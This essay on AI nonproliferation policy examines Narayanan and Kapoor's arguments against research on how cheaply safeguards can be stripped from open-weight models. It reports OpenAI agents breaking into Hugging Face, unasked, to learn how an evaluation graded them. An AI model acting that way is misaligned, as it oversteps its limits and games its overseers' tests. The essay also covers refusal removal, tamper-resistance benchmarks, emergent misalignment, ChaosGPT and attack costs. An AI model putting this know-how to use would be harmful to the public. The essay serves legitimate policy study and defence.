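# Rejecting AI nonproliferation when open models can be cheaply turned to harm

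## Narayanan and Kapoor's case against AI nonproliferation

AI nonproliferation is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI capabilities. It is appealing because governments can watch the companies or states that hold the most capable systems if there are only a handful of them. Its advocates often point to misuse, which is deliberate harm done with the help of AI, such as breaking into a hospital's computers or making a pathogen.

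Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, argued against AI nonproliferation in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They urged policymakers to prepare society to withstand misuse instead, and added that limits on access concentrate power. Their position is hardest to defend when anyone can download a model and, for little money, turn it to destructive ends.

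### Open models, safeguards and defences

A language model consists mainly of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and customers send requests to it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending patient records outside the building. But the developer cannot see what the hospital or any other user does with its copy, and cannot switch that copy off.

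Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a small dataset to change how it behaves. A law firm might fine-tune a model on its old contracts so that it drafts new ones in the house style. Someone else might use the same procedure to make a model answer questions it used to refuse. Steering is the broader term for any alteration that changes what a trained model will do or pursue. The steering cost is the money, skill and time needed to make an existing model serve a chosen end. It excludes the cost of training the model from scratch, which the original developer has already paid.

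A safeguard is a measure in or around a model that is meant to stop harmful use. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as how to synthesize a nerve agent, and companies that host closed models can add filters that scan requests and answers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the filters. The trained refusals are in the downloaded weights, so their effectiveness depends on tamper resistance, the degree to which a safeguard survives deliberate changes to the weights.

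Resilience is the capacity of a society or system to withstand harm, limit it and recover from it. A hospital with offline backups, for instance, can restore its records after an extortion attack, regardless of who wrote the malware or what tools they used. Much of resilience consists of downstream defence, which is protection outside the AI model, either where an attack hits its target or where the attacker gets supplies. For example, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check each order for dangerous sequences. The offense-defense balance is whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more at the same level of spending. A program that finds software flaws is useful to both, but it favours defence if owners repair the flaws before attackers exploit them and offence if repairs lag.

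### The argument of 2025

Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to describe technologies such as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything over decades while people stayed in control of them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that the core of their thesis is this causal picture of technology and society, whatever AI's particular impacts turn out to be. They describe what they take to be the median outcome, attach no probabilities to it and leave military AI aside. Their case against nonproliferation fits within this causal picture but has its own premises, some of which a reader can accept while doubting others.

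One premise of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that trained refusals are brittle and will remain so, because whether a capability does harm depends on context that the model usually lacks. Their example is phishing, email fraud that tricks people into giving up their passwords. An attacker targeting an employee of a large company might use AI to scan social media profiles, find people who have posted personal details, write each of them a persuasive message and then exploit the accounts whose passwords he obtains. None of these tasks is malicious in itself. The harm comes from how he combines them, and the combination exists only in his own code, outside the model. A request for a persuasive email reads the same whether it comes from a marketing department or a thief, so refusals strict enough to stop the thief will also stop the marketers.

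Narayanan and Kapoor compare the search for a model that nobody can misuse to the search for a computer that nobody can use for bad things, as they had in their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. A developer could try to give the model the context it lacks, for instance through wide access to the user's personal information. They object that this breaks the security rule of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its task requires, and that it opens a new way to steal personal data. They see some use in alignment, by which they mean here the training that produces refusals and better manners. It has made chatbots less biased and less offensive, and it can hinder what they call casual threat actors.

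Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the weakness of refusals that the main defences belong downstream of the model. Against phishing, these are filters that scan incoming email, browsers that block malicious websites, operating systems that prevent unauthorised access, and staff training. None of them acts on the AI that wrote the message. Security engineers built these defences over decades against human attackers, and Narayanan and Kapoor want governments and companies to strengthen them against attackers who use AI. In cybersecurity more widely, they would expand programmes for finding vulnerabilities. For biological weapons, they would place defences at the points where an attacker must buy materials and pass screening. The inference is sound, but it establishes only where defences should be placed, not whether they will hold. Phishing is also a favourable example because a successful attack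 rarely causes deaths.

Narayanan and Kapoor's hope that defenses against misuse will hold rests largely on the premise that AI often helps defenders. A software company can use a model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers find them. In the essay's main example, Google built language models into its fuzzing tools, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks, and found security problems in open-source software more effectively. AI can also improve the screening of DNA orders and help moderators spot coordinated influence campaigns. If developers train models to be useless for such work, defenders lose the tool, but a motivated adversary can still train his own. Whether AI helps defenders is an empirical question in each field, so Narayanan and Kapoor write that access to AI "often" improves the balance between attackers and defenders, and that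 restricting vulnerability detection would be counterproductive unless that balance changes.

They also argue that governments could not enforce nonproliferation. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread, and many organisations share their code, data and training methods in full. States and rich companies can easily afford to train such models. Better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else, making surveillance of data centres less and less practical. Criminals can ignore a licensing rule. An effective regime would need unprecedented international coordination and measures that grow harsher as capabilities become more accessible. Nearly all of these reasons concern building models. They are much less relevant to whether a government could stop a law-abiding company from publishing the weights of a model it has already built.

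Their remaining premise is that nonproliferation does damage even where it works. With fewer suppliers, many applications depend on the same model, so a flaw in it affects all of them. Similarly, worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. A country that relies on scarcity also neglects other defences, which leaves it badly prepared when weights leak or an adversary learns to train its own model. Only researchers at a few companies would have the deep access that safety research needs. Market power would also be concentrated in those companies, and the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) extends this worry to government agencies that control access.

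### What resilience and nonproliferation include

Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who distinguish four ways of governing a new technology: risk analysis and precaution before harm occurs, and liability and resilience after it. In practice, resilience also begins before harm occurs, because people must prepare in order to limit the damage. Narayanan and Kapoor name the release of an open-weight model and the theft of a closed one among the shocks a society should prepare for. They want such shocks to be less likely to cause harm, and any harm they do cause to be smaller.

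They sort the proposed measures into four groups:

- Broad societal resilience, which means protecting the foundations of democracy, especially those that AI weakens, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- Prerequisites for good defence and good policy: research on AI risks, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public AI literacy, and more trust within a divided AI community.
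- Measures that help whatever AI becomes, among them early warning systems, defences against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and compulsory reports of adverse events.
- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. These include more competition, also through open model releases, wide availability of AI for defence, and several regulators in place of one.

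Narayanan and Kapoor consider the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope for consensus on them. Open-weight release falls in the fourth group, which they recommend only "cautiously", for now, and with readiness to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. People who cite the essay as a plain endorsement of open weights overlook these conditions. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, also attaches conditions to openness. It pairs openness with concrete investment in public and institutional readiness, and warns that even well-meant openness can undermine safety without the ability to monitor and respond to misuse.

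Narayanan and Kapoor define nonproliferation very broadly. It includes export controls on hardware or software, licences to build or distribute powerful AI, and bans on open-weight models. They also describe it as a mindset that places control as high up as possible, with governments or developers, whereas the resilience mindset would usually place it as low as possible, with the organisations and people who use AI. They therefore also count removing dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both harmless and harmful applications) from models, limiting others' ability to fine-tune a model, and building systems that make safety decisions on their own or collect more data about users to judge their intent. Another example is "AI organizations", large groups of AI agents that a developer controls and runs in parallel with human institutions. They believe that, with "limited exceptions", such measures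 reduce resilience in the long run.

Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of nonproliferation is wide enough to cover measures that affect users very differently. A ban on open weights takes the whole model away from everyone, while removing a narrow body of knowledge about pathogens leaves a hospital or a law firm with almost everything it wanted. The width matters for open-weight models because, before publishing the weights, a developer can change them in two main ways to make the model harder to turn to harm, by removing dangerous knowledge and by making fine-tuning harder. Both are among the measures Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly reject.

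### Thompson's objection and the reply of 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson admires the essay but doubts its conclusion about risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) grants that bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs and early safety chaos are all normal for a new technology, and that contests between attack and defence usually settle into a new equilibrium. He then asks what follows if the thesis is wrong. Many technologists expect AI systems that write their own code to build better successors, which would do the same in turn. Thompson contrasts this with cars, which changed the world but never turned themselves into fighter jets. He cites an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that there is a 60 percent chance of AI reaching this threshold by 2028. Capabilities could then appear faster than laws and governments can absorb them.

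Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. As they report his argument, Thompson points to cyber and biological risks and holds that AI is abnormal because some of its dangers are emergent, appearing in finished models and surprising even the developers. He concludes that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation to keep companies from selling products that are too dangerous. For models with published weights, this part of his objection is stronger than the part about self-improvement, because a developer may not know everything a model can do when it releases the weights and cannot take them back after finding out.

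Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's reply concerns the drawbacks of such regulation. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies for what others do with their tools, and bypasses ordinary lawmaking. They cite the American government's attempt to control encryption software in the name of law enforcement. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the public has also accepted wider government powers, as it did after the terrorism that followed the invention of dynamite. But they think AI would be hard to control for long because, unlike a nuclear weapon, it does not depend on scarce physical material.

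In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan also say outright that harm need not spread as slowly as AI adoption, correcting a common misreading of their 2025 essay. The essay argues that AI spreads slowly through the economy because firms must redesign their work around it, but an attacker has no workflow to redesign and no regulator to satisfy. Their case on misuse rests on the offense-defense balance and on society's ability to build resilience, not on slow diffusion.

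Narayanan and Kapoor name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as under-defended, and these are the kind of organisations that they say adopt technology slowly. Slow diffusion therefore holds back defenders but not attackers, an awkward consequence that they do not draw out. It is a reason to start early on resilience, as they want, but also a reason to buy time.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI might "once again upset the offense-defense balance" and that the transition will not be smooth by default. They also accept that testing models before release, if governments do it well, could give defenders more time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. In policy terms, this time is an adaptation buffer, the period defenders have to prepare between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability.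 Narayanan and Kapoor think the buffer is short. Its length is limited by the open-model lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. They put the gap between the frontier and what the public can get at a few months at most. If nonproliferation can delay access by only a few months, they argue, investment in resilience is the urgent task.

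Others find the same lag alarming. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities, in April 2026, some commentators argued that an open-weight equivalent would appear before the world's digital infrastructure was ready. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, published in the newsletter Interconnects, rejects this argument for turning many unknowns into one broad policy that could itself weaken cyber defence.

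Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is politically harder than nonproliferation. It needs legislation, money, cooperation between agencies and fast warnings to thousands of organisations, whereas a president can restrict a company with a signature. They call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They still prefer resilience because a society that relies mainly on nonproliferation will suffer more when a breakthrough makes capable models cheap to train. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give resilience more emphasis. They favour a broad portfolio of defences that includes alignment, and argue that resilience, the most neglected part, must become central.

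### Where the cost of steering enters

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor define misaligned AI as AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user. The developer of a closed model can set rules that users cannot change, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads a model's weights takes over the developer's role. They write the standing instructions, decide which filters run, and can fine-tune away refusals they dislike. The better engineers get at making models reliably do what their operator intends, the more useful those models become to this person, whatever they intend. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that "we" can and should keep under control, but that "we" includes people who want to do harm.

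The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) uses the example of ChaosGPT, an AI agent that an anonymous developer set up in 2023 and told to be destructive, seek power and destroy humanity. It posted a tweet about eliminating human beings and did nothing worse. The episode is good evidence that somebody will give an AI such an order, but little evidence of how dangerous that would be, since the agent lacked the ability to carry it out. The critique also argues that the most concrete catastrophic risk, an engineered pathogen, doesn't require AI to act independently, only to help a person who wants one. It accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about resilience can survive its objections.

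A steered model poses a different danger from the incidents of summer 2026, because someone has asked it to do harm. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI's agents, without being asked, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to learn how an evaluation was grading them.

Narayanan and Kapoor already assume that refusals fail against a determined attacker, so cheap steering does not refute their premise about safeguards. The phishing attacker in their example needs only a series of innocent requests, with no steering. The notes to the 2025 essay cite a 2023 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. According to its title, fine-tuning compromises a model's safety even when users do not intend it.

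Refusals deter casual attackers only as long as steering the model around them takes more effort than those attackers will make. Researchers have published measurements on removing refusals from open-weight models. If one skilled person can do this for little money and upload the result, everyone else needs only to download it, leaving downstream defences as the only protection. Suppose, purely for illustration, that refusals turn away nine in ten casual attempts and downstream defences stop 99 in 100 of the rest. One attempt in a thousand succeeds. Without refusals, one in a hundred succeeds, even though the downstream defences are as good as before.

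Cheap modification of open models both weakens and supports Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI helps defenders. A bank's security team, like an attacker, can remove the refusals from an open-weight model and use it to find flaws in the bank's own software. This addresses their complaint about models that developers have made useless for defence, but only defenders with such a team benefit, and a rural hospital may not have one. Their claims about single points of failure and concentrated power hardly depend on how cheaply models can be turned to harm, because those claims concern who supplies models and who may build them.

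Export controls and the surveillance of training runs do little to stop an attacker who starts from a published model, because he needs no data centre and may need few advanced chips. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor. But it also makes control over publication more valuable, because publication is the last point at which anyone can decide who gets the capability. For the most capable models, a small number of identifiable companies make that decision. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that another developer will publish something similar within months. The defences they rely on would have to be working by then, because a model that takes little effort to alter could be used for harm almost as soon as it is released.

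## What it costs to turn an open model to harmful use

Turning an open-weight model to harmful use can mean removing its refusals, so that it answers questions it was already able to answer, or adding a skill it lacks, such as breaking into a well-defended network. It can also mean running the model as an agent, in a loop with access to software tools, and giving it a destructive goal to pursue over many steps without further prompting. Removing refusals is cheap, as several research groups have confirmed. Adding a skill may cost millions of dollars, and the most detailed public attempt gained little. A destructive agent is cheap to set up, but there is hardly any evidence that cheap alteration makes one reliable.

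### Removing refusals

In a 2023 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Afterwards it complied with almost any harmful request. GPT-3.5 Turbo was a closed model, so they had to use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the company can screen the training data.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) says that tampering with open-weight models "may only take minutes and cost tens of dollars". The paper, a survey of the field, gives this estimate in passing and did not measure it, but applies it even to models that withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning. A step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples, and ordinary refusals usually fail within dozens of steps.

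Removing a model's safeguards also takes less skill than it used to. According to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, a free tool now automates the process and can finish in a few minutes. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that this used to be a job for a senior data scientist at a leading lab, and that anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop can now do it. A laptop at that price can hold only a small model, so his figure is weak evidence about the cost of modifying the strongest open models. AI companies have spent millions of dollars building these safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026).

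Most users don't need to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because others have already done so and uploaded the result. WXXI News reported that in May 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. The study *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) covers 8,608 repositories of models with modified safeguards. These are counts of uploads, not users, and the same model can appear many times. But they show that most people can now get an altered model in the time it takes to download a file.

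Removing refusals adds no knowledge, so what a user gains depends on what the model learned in training. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured how this gain grows with size in Meta's Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). To remove refusals, they fine-tuned the models on just 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then asked each model 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons and recorded how often it complied. They also tested each model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology whose questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. They multiplied the compliance rate by the accuracy and called the product "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the change in this product when someone removes the safeguards.

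The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 percent. Accuracy rose from about 55 percent for the smallest model to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing the refusals barely changed it. Multiplying accuracy by compliance gives a model that answers 85 percent of the test correctly a score of 0.04 at 5 percent compliance and 0.81 at 95 percent. With refusals intact, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so anyone who tested only the released versions would have concluded that the largest was about as safe as the smallest.

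The measure is crude because the test offers four options, so a fully compliant model that guessed at random would still score about 0.25. Picking the right answer from a list is also very different from guiding someone through laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues warn that they may have overestimated the danger if models do worse on dangerous questions than on harmless ones. The trend is more believable than the scores themselves, and it also appeared in a second family of models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. An attacker need not sacrifice much quality either. Fine-tuning lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, but a cheaper method that involves no training barely changed them.

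### Adding a missing skill

An attacker who wants a model to do something it does badly has to train it, which takes specialist data, engineers and much more computing. OpenAI ran the most thorough public test of what such an attacker might achieve. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, the company had its own researchers make the model as dangerous as they could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The budget is an assumption about the attacker, not the cost of the experiment.

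They first removed the refusals with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for the desired kind of answer. The refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and gave it expert material, including laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. They noted that a novice probably could not have assembled some of this data.

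The biology scores rose considerably. On one set of long-form questions about creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model beat the experts' baseline of about 20 percent. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the others. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" capability level, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that its safety advisory group concluded the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level either, in biology or in cybersecurity.

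In cybersecurity, the extra training achieved almost nothing. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles and then tested it on professional-level ones, where its score rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, which require an attacker to chain many steps together, every model they tested scored zero unless it received hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its score. It failed because it mismanaged its time, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too early. These weaknesses affect any long task, and the developer had already trained hard to reduce them.

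Even in biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding web search, which together cost much less than the budget the researchers assumed. An attacker with little money could therefore have gotten much of the improvement in gpt-oss that a well-funded one could.

How reassuring this is depends on how hard OpenAI tried and how well the result carries over to other models. The company was testing its own product and used the findings to justify releasing it, but it also had better training tools than almost any attacker. Wallace and colleagues list reasons they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve: their datasets were small, they gave the model only simple tools, and they did not train it further on the hazardous documents OpenAI had removed from its original data. They also compared the altered gpt-oss with unaltered versions of other open models, which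 a determined attacker could make more capable. And they warn against judging each release only by how much it adds to what is already available, because a series of small additions can still reach a dangerous level.

It is harder to apply this result to 2026 models. A model that manages long tasks better than gpt-oss did might gain more from specialist training, or might need none. Casper and colleagues know of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning before release, and there seems to be no comparable public study of the strongest 2026 models. Altered versions appear anyway. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that a Palo Alto startup launched a version of GLM-5.3 without many of its usual safeguards at the end of August, the same month the Chinese company Z.ai released the original.

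### Giving an agent a lasting destructive goal

A person who wants a destructive agent can write the goal into its standing instructions, as ChaosGPT's developer did, and have a program repeat them at every step. Once the model no longer refuses, the only cost is running it. The person could also try to train the goal into the weights, so that the agent pursues it without being instructed to.

The best-known evidence on what such training might do comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. The examples contained no hostility to people, but when asked unrelated questions, the altered model sometimes praised the idea of AI enslaving humans or gave dangerous advice. It did so in about 20 percent of answers to a selected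 set of questions, and the original model never did. They found a weaker effect in open-weight models. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This suggests that the model had learned something about the assistant's apparent intent, beyond the habit of writing bad code.

Training on six thousand short examples is cheap enough that money would not stop anyone from producing a model like this. But it would be a poor weapon, because a long operation needs consistency and about 80 percent of the model's answers to those questions were not misaligned. If an agent must take 50 steps in a row and one lapse ruins the operation, an agent that serves its goal 95 percent of the time at each step finishes about 8 percent of its attempts. At 99 percent, it finishes about 60 percent. Real agents can recover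 from some lapses, so these figures only illustrate how quickly small inconsistencies add up.

A broadly malicious model would also be less useful to an attacker than an obedient one. Betley and colleagues' model had learned to put security flaws in code without telling the person who asked for it, so it could do the same to an attacker who asked for malware. Removing a model's refusals already gives him roughly what he needs, which is a model that does whatever he asks.

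Hostile answers in a chat are also weak evidence that a model can carry out a plan. The weaknesses that made gpt-oss fail in the simulated networks would also make an agent with a destructive goal fail. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 show that some closed models can sustain a complicated attack, but that ability came from their developer's expensive training. There is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning can make a model behave badly in general, but almost none that it can give an open model a destructive goal that lasts through a long and realistic task. The risk could grow even if methods of steering models don't improve, because the same written instruction would be more dangerous when given to a more capable open model.

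### Attempts to make refusals resist tampering

Developers could make an open model harder to turn to harmful use by training it to resist fine-tuning that would undo its safeguards. Some methods simulate an attacker during training and adjust the weights until the attacker's changes have less effect. Others disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful material. Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so these defences aim only to make an attack too much trouble to be worth attempting.

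Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of fine-tuning steps a defence survives. Papers that propose a new defence often report thousands or tens of thousands of steps, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best of these defences survive only several hundred when other researchers attack them. This is partly because the result depends heavily on settings such as how strongly each step changes the weights, so a defence can look robust because its inventors attacked it with poor settings.

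In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set out to remove that advantage. They subjected 21 open-weight models to nine kinds of tampering and ran 40 trials for each combination of model and attack to find the most damaging settings. They scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. Without that condition, they could have raised the harmfulness score by wrecking the model. In one case, accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 59 to 18 percent, which would make the model little use to an attacker.

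All 21 models could be turned to harmful use. The worst attack on each produced a harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Five were versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened. The most effective of these defences lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 0.45 to about 0.18. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven published defences themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Most of their models were small, but in early tests two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to alter.

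The defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 percent harmful data. One defence, tuned for this case, reduced one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. That could keep a law firm from accidentally weakening a model's refusals when it fine-tunes the model on its own contracts. In these tests, even harmless data weakened refusals to some degree. The defence would do little against someone who wants to remove the refusals. Narayanan and Kapoor's pessimism about refusals therefore fits the 2026 evidence. Their objection to limits on fine-tuning matters little for now, because nobody knows how to build a limit that works.

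### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A developer can instead keep the dangerous material out of the training data, leaving little for an attacker to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model received all the data. For the others, the researchers searched the data for telltale terms drawn from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their strictest filter discarded every document with two or more of these terms, which removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in a shorter final phase. A milder version had a small language model review the suspicious documents in the final phase and keep the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase to about 5 percent.

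The filtered models did poorly on hazardous biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then fine-tuned the models on text about biological threats. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as defences added after training had withstood. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing used for training.

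By a rough calculation, the computing for an attack of this size costs about $26. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 6.9 billion parameters and 300 million tokens require roughly 12 billion billion operations. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI, can realistically do about 400 trillion a second, so one chip would need about nine hours, at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. The attack failed to restore the knowledge fully, so full restoration would cost at least that much. The attacker's larger problem is finding 300 million tokens of relevant text, about 2,000 books' worth, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is.

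The attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. An added safeguard that scrambles the processing of such material helped, but none of their defences stopped an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The filtered model may still be less helpful than one that learned the subject in training, just as a layman gets less out of a virology paper than a virologist does. Casper and colleagues find this plausible but say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested it directly in large models.

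OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed some hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with a similar closed model whose biology data had not been halved, and found no clear difference in biological ability. Halving the data on a subject is much milder than discarding nearly every document that touches on it, which may explain the contrast with *Deep Ignorance*. Larger models may also learn more from whatever the filter misses. Developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to settle the question.

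Filtering training data suits biology better than programming, because much of the dangerous biological knowledge is specialised and sits in recognisable documents. A model that drafts contracts or summarises patient records loses little if it has never read about the genetic engineering of viruses. A vaccine laboratory would lose more, though it could give the model the papers it needs. In programming, a model learns to exploit flaws from the same text that teaches it to fix them, and that text is scattered through ordinary code, bug reports and manuals. Removing all of it would leave a poor programming assistant and deprive defenders of the tool that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to have. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open question for filtering. The gpt-oss results also suggest that filtering is a poor fit for cybersecurity,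 since that model was held back by a lack of general competence at long tasks, and no developer would want to filter out that competence.

Developers also have to filter the data before training, so filtering doesn't help with models that are already public, and it does little for society if a rival publishes an unfiltered model of similar ability. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to removing dual-use knowledge looks too broad for hazardous biology, where a narrow filter raises the cost of turning a model to harmful use more than any other safeguard tested so far and leaves almost all other uses unaffected.

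### The cost of running a large model

The steering cost by definition excludes the cost of running the model afterwards, which can be the larger of the two for the largest open models. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a standard machine with eight of them has 640. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it did not fit on the eight-chip machine that Dombrowski and colleagues used. They had to compress it and write separate code to fine-tune it.

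A model with a trillion parameters, about the size of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025, needs 1,000 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, so an attacker would rent two machines with 16 chips in total. The figures in the table are based on the same assumed price of $3 per chip per hour and an assumed four hours to remove the refusals.

| What the attacker does | Chips | Hours | Cost |
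|---|---|---|---|
| Removes the refusals | 16 | 4 | $192 |
| Runs the model for one working day | 16 | 8 | $384 |
| Runs an agent day and night for 30 days | 16 | 720 | $34,560 |

On these assumptions, running the agent for a month costs 180 times as much as the steering. If he downloads a version that someone else has already altered, the first line drops to zero and the last stays the same. Heavier compression could roughly halve the cost by fitting the model on eight chips, probably at some loss of quality. A budget of $1 million, the low end of what OpenAI's researchers assumed for adding skills, would rent about 460 chips for a month.

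These sums matter most to someone who wants to run a very capable agent around the clock. A person with a few questions needs the machines for only an hour or two, and a smaller model might do. He can also pay someone else to run the model. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, customers can use an altered GLM-5.3 through a web browser, without their own hardware. The company presents the service as a tool for security teams and says it is working on preventing violence, but it does not yet have robust identity checks. A customer has less privacy than someone who runs a downloaded model, because the company could keep records of his requests. It could also close his account.

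## How cheaper steering changes the number and success of attacks

An attacker who can remove a model's refusals for a few hundred dollars still has to pay for the rest of the attack. In simplified form:

*total attack cost = steering + computing + materials + skilled labour*

Two hypothetical attackers start from the same open-weight model. Each spends $200 removing its refusals and $2,800 running it. One plans a physical attack that needs $100,000 of equipment and supplies and $47,000 of skilled help. The other plans an email fraud that needs no materials, and he does all the work himself. Without an open model, he might have to train his own. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million.

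| Illustrative cost | Physical attack, open model | Email fraud, open model | Email fraud, own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, or training from scratch | $200 | $200 | $4,600,000 |
| Computing | $2,800 | $2,800 | $2,800 |
| Materials | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Skilled labour | $47,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $150,000 | $3,000 | $4,602,800 |

If steering became free, the physical attacker would save about 0.1 percent of their costs, whereas the fraudster saves more than 99.9 percent when someone publishes a suitable model. Training costs also fall without any open release. Two years after GPT-3, Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. Even at that price, the published model would save the fraudster about 99 percent.

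Comparing the cost of an open model with the cost of training one overstates how much the open model saves a fraudster, because hardly any fraudster would train his own. He would write the emails himself or get them from a closed model through a series of innocent-looking requests, as the phishing attacker in Narayanan and Kapoor's example does. Compared with these options, an open model saves him little money, though it gives him privacy and access that nobody can revoke. It saves him the millions that training would cost only if he needs abilities that the developers of closed models manage to keep from him.

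Skilled labour is the important cost for the physical attacker. A model that could do half of the specialists' work would save him $23,500, more than a hundred times what he paid for steering. It might also let him carry out an attack that he could not otherwise arrange at any price, since a specialist who learns the work's purpose may go to the police. Cheap steering therefore matters for physical attacks only to the extent that the model can replace skilled people.

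### From attempts to successes

Lower costs can lead more people to try. How many succeed then depends on the defences:

*expected successes = attempts × share that defences miss*

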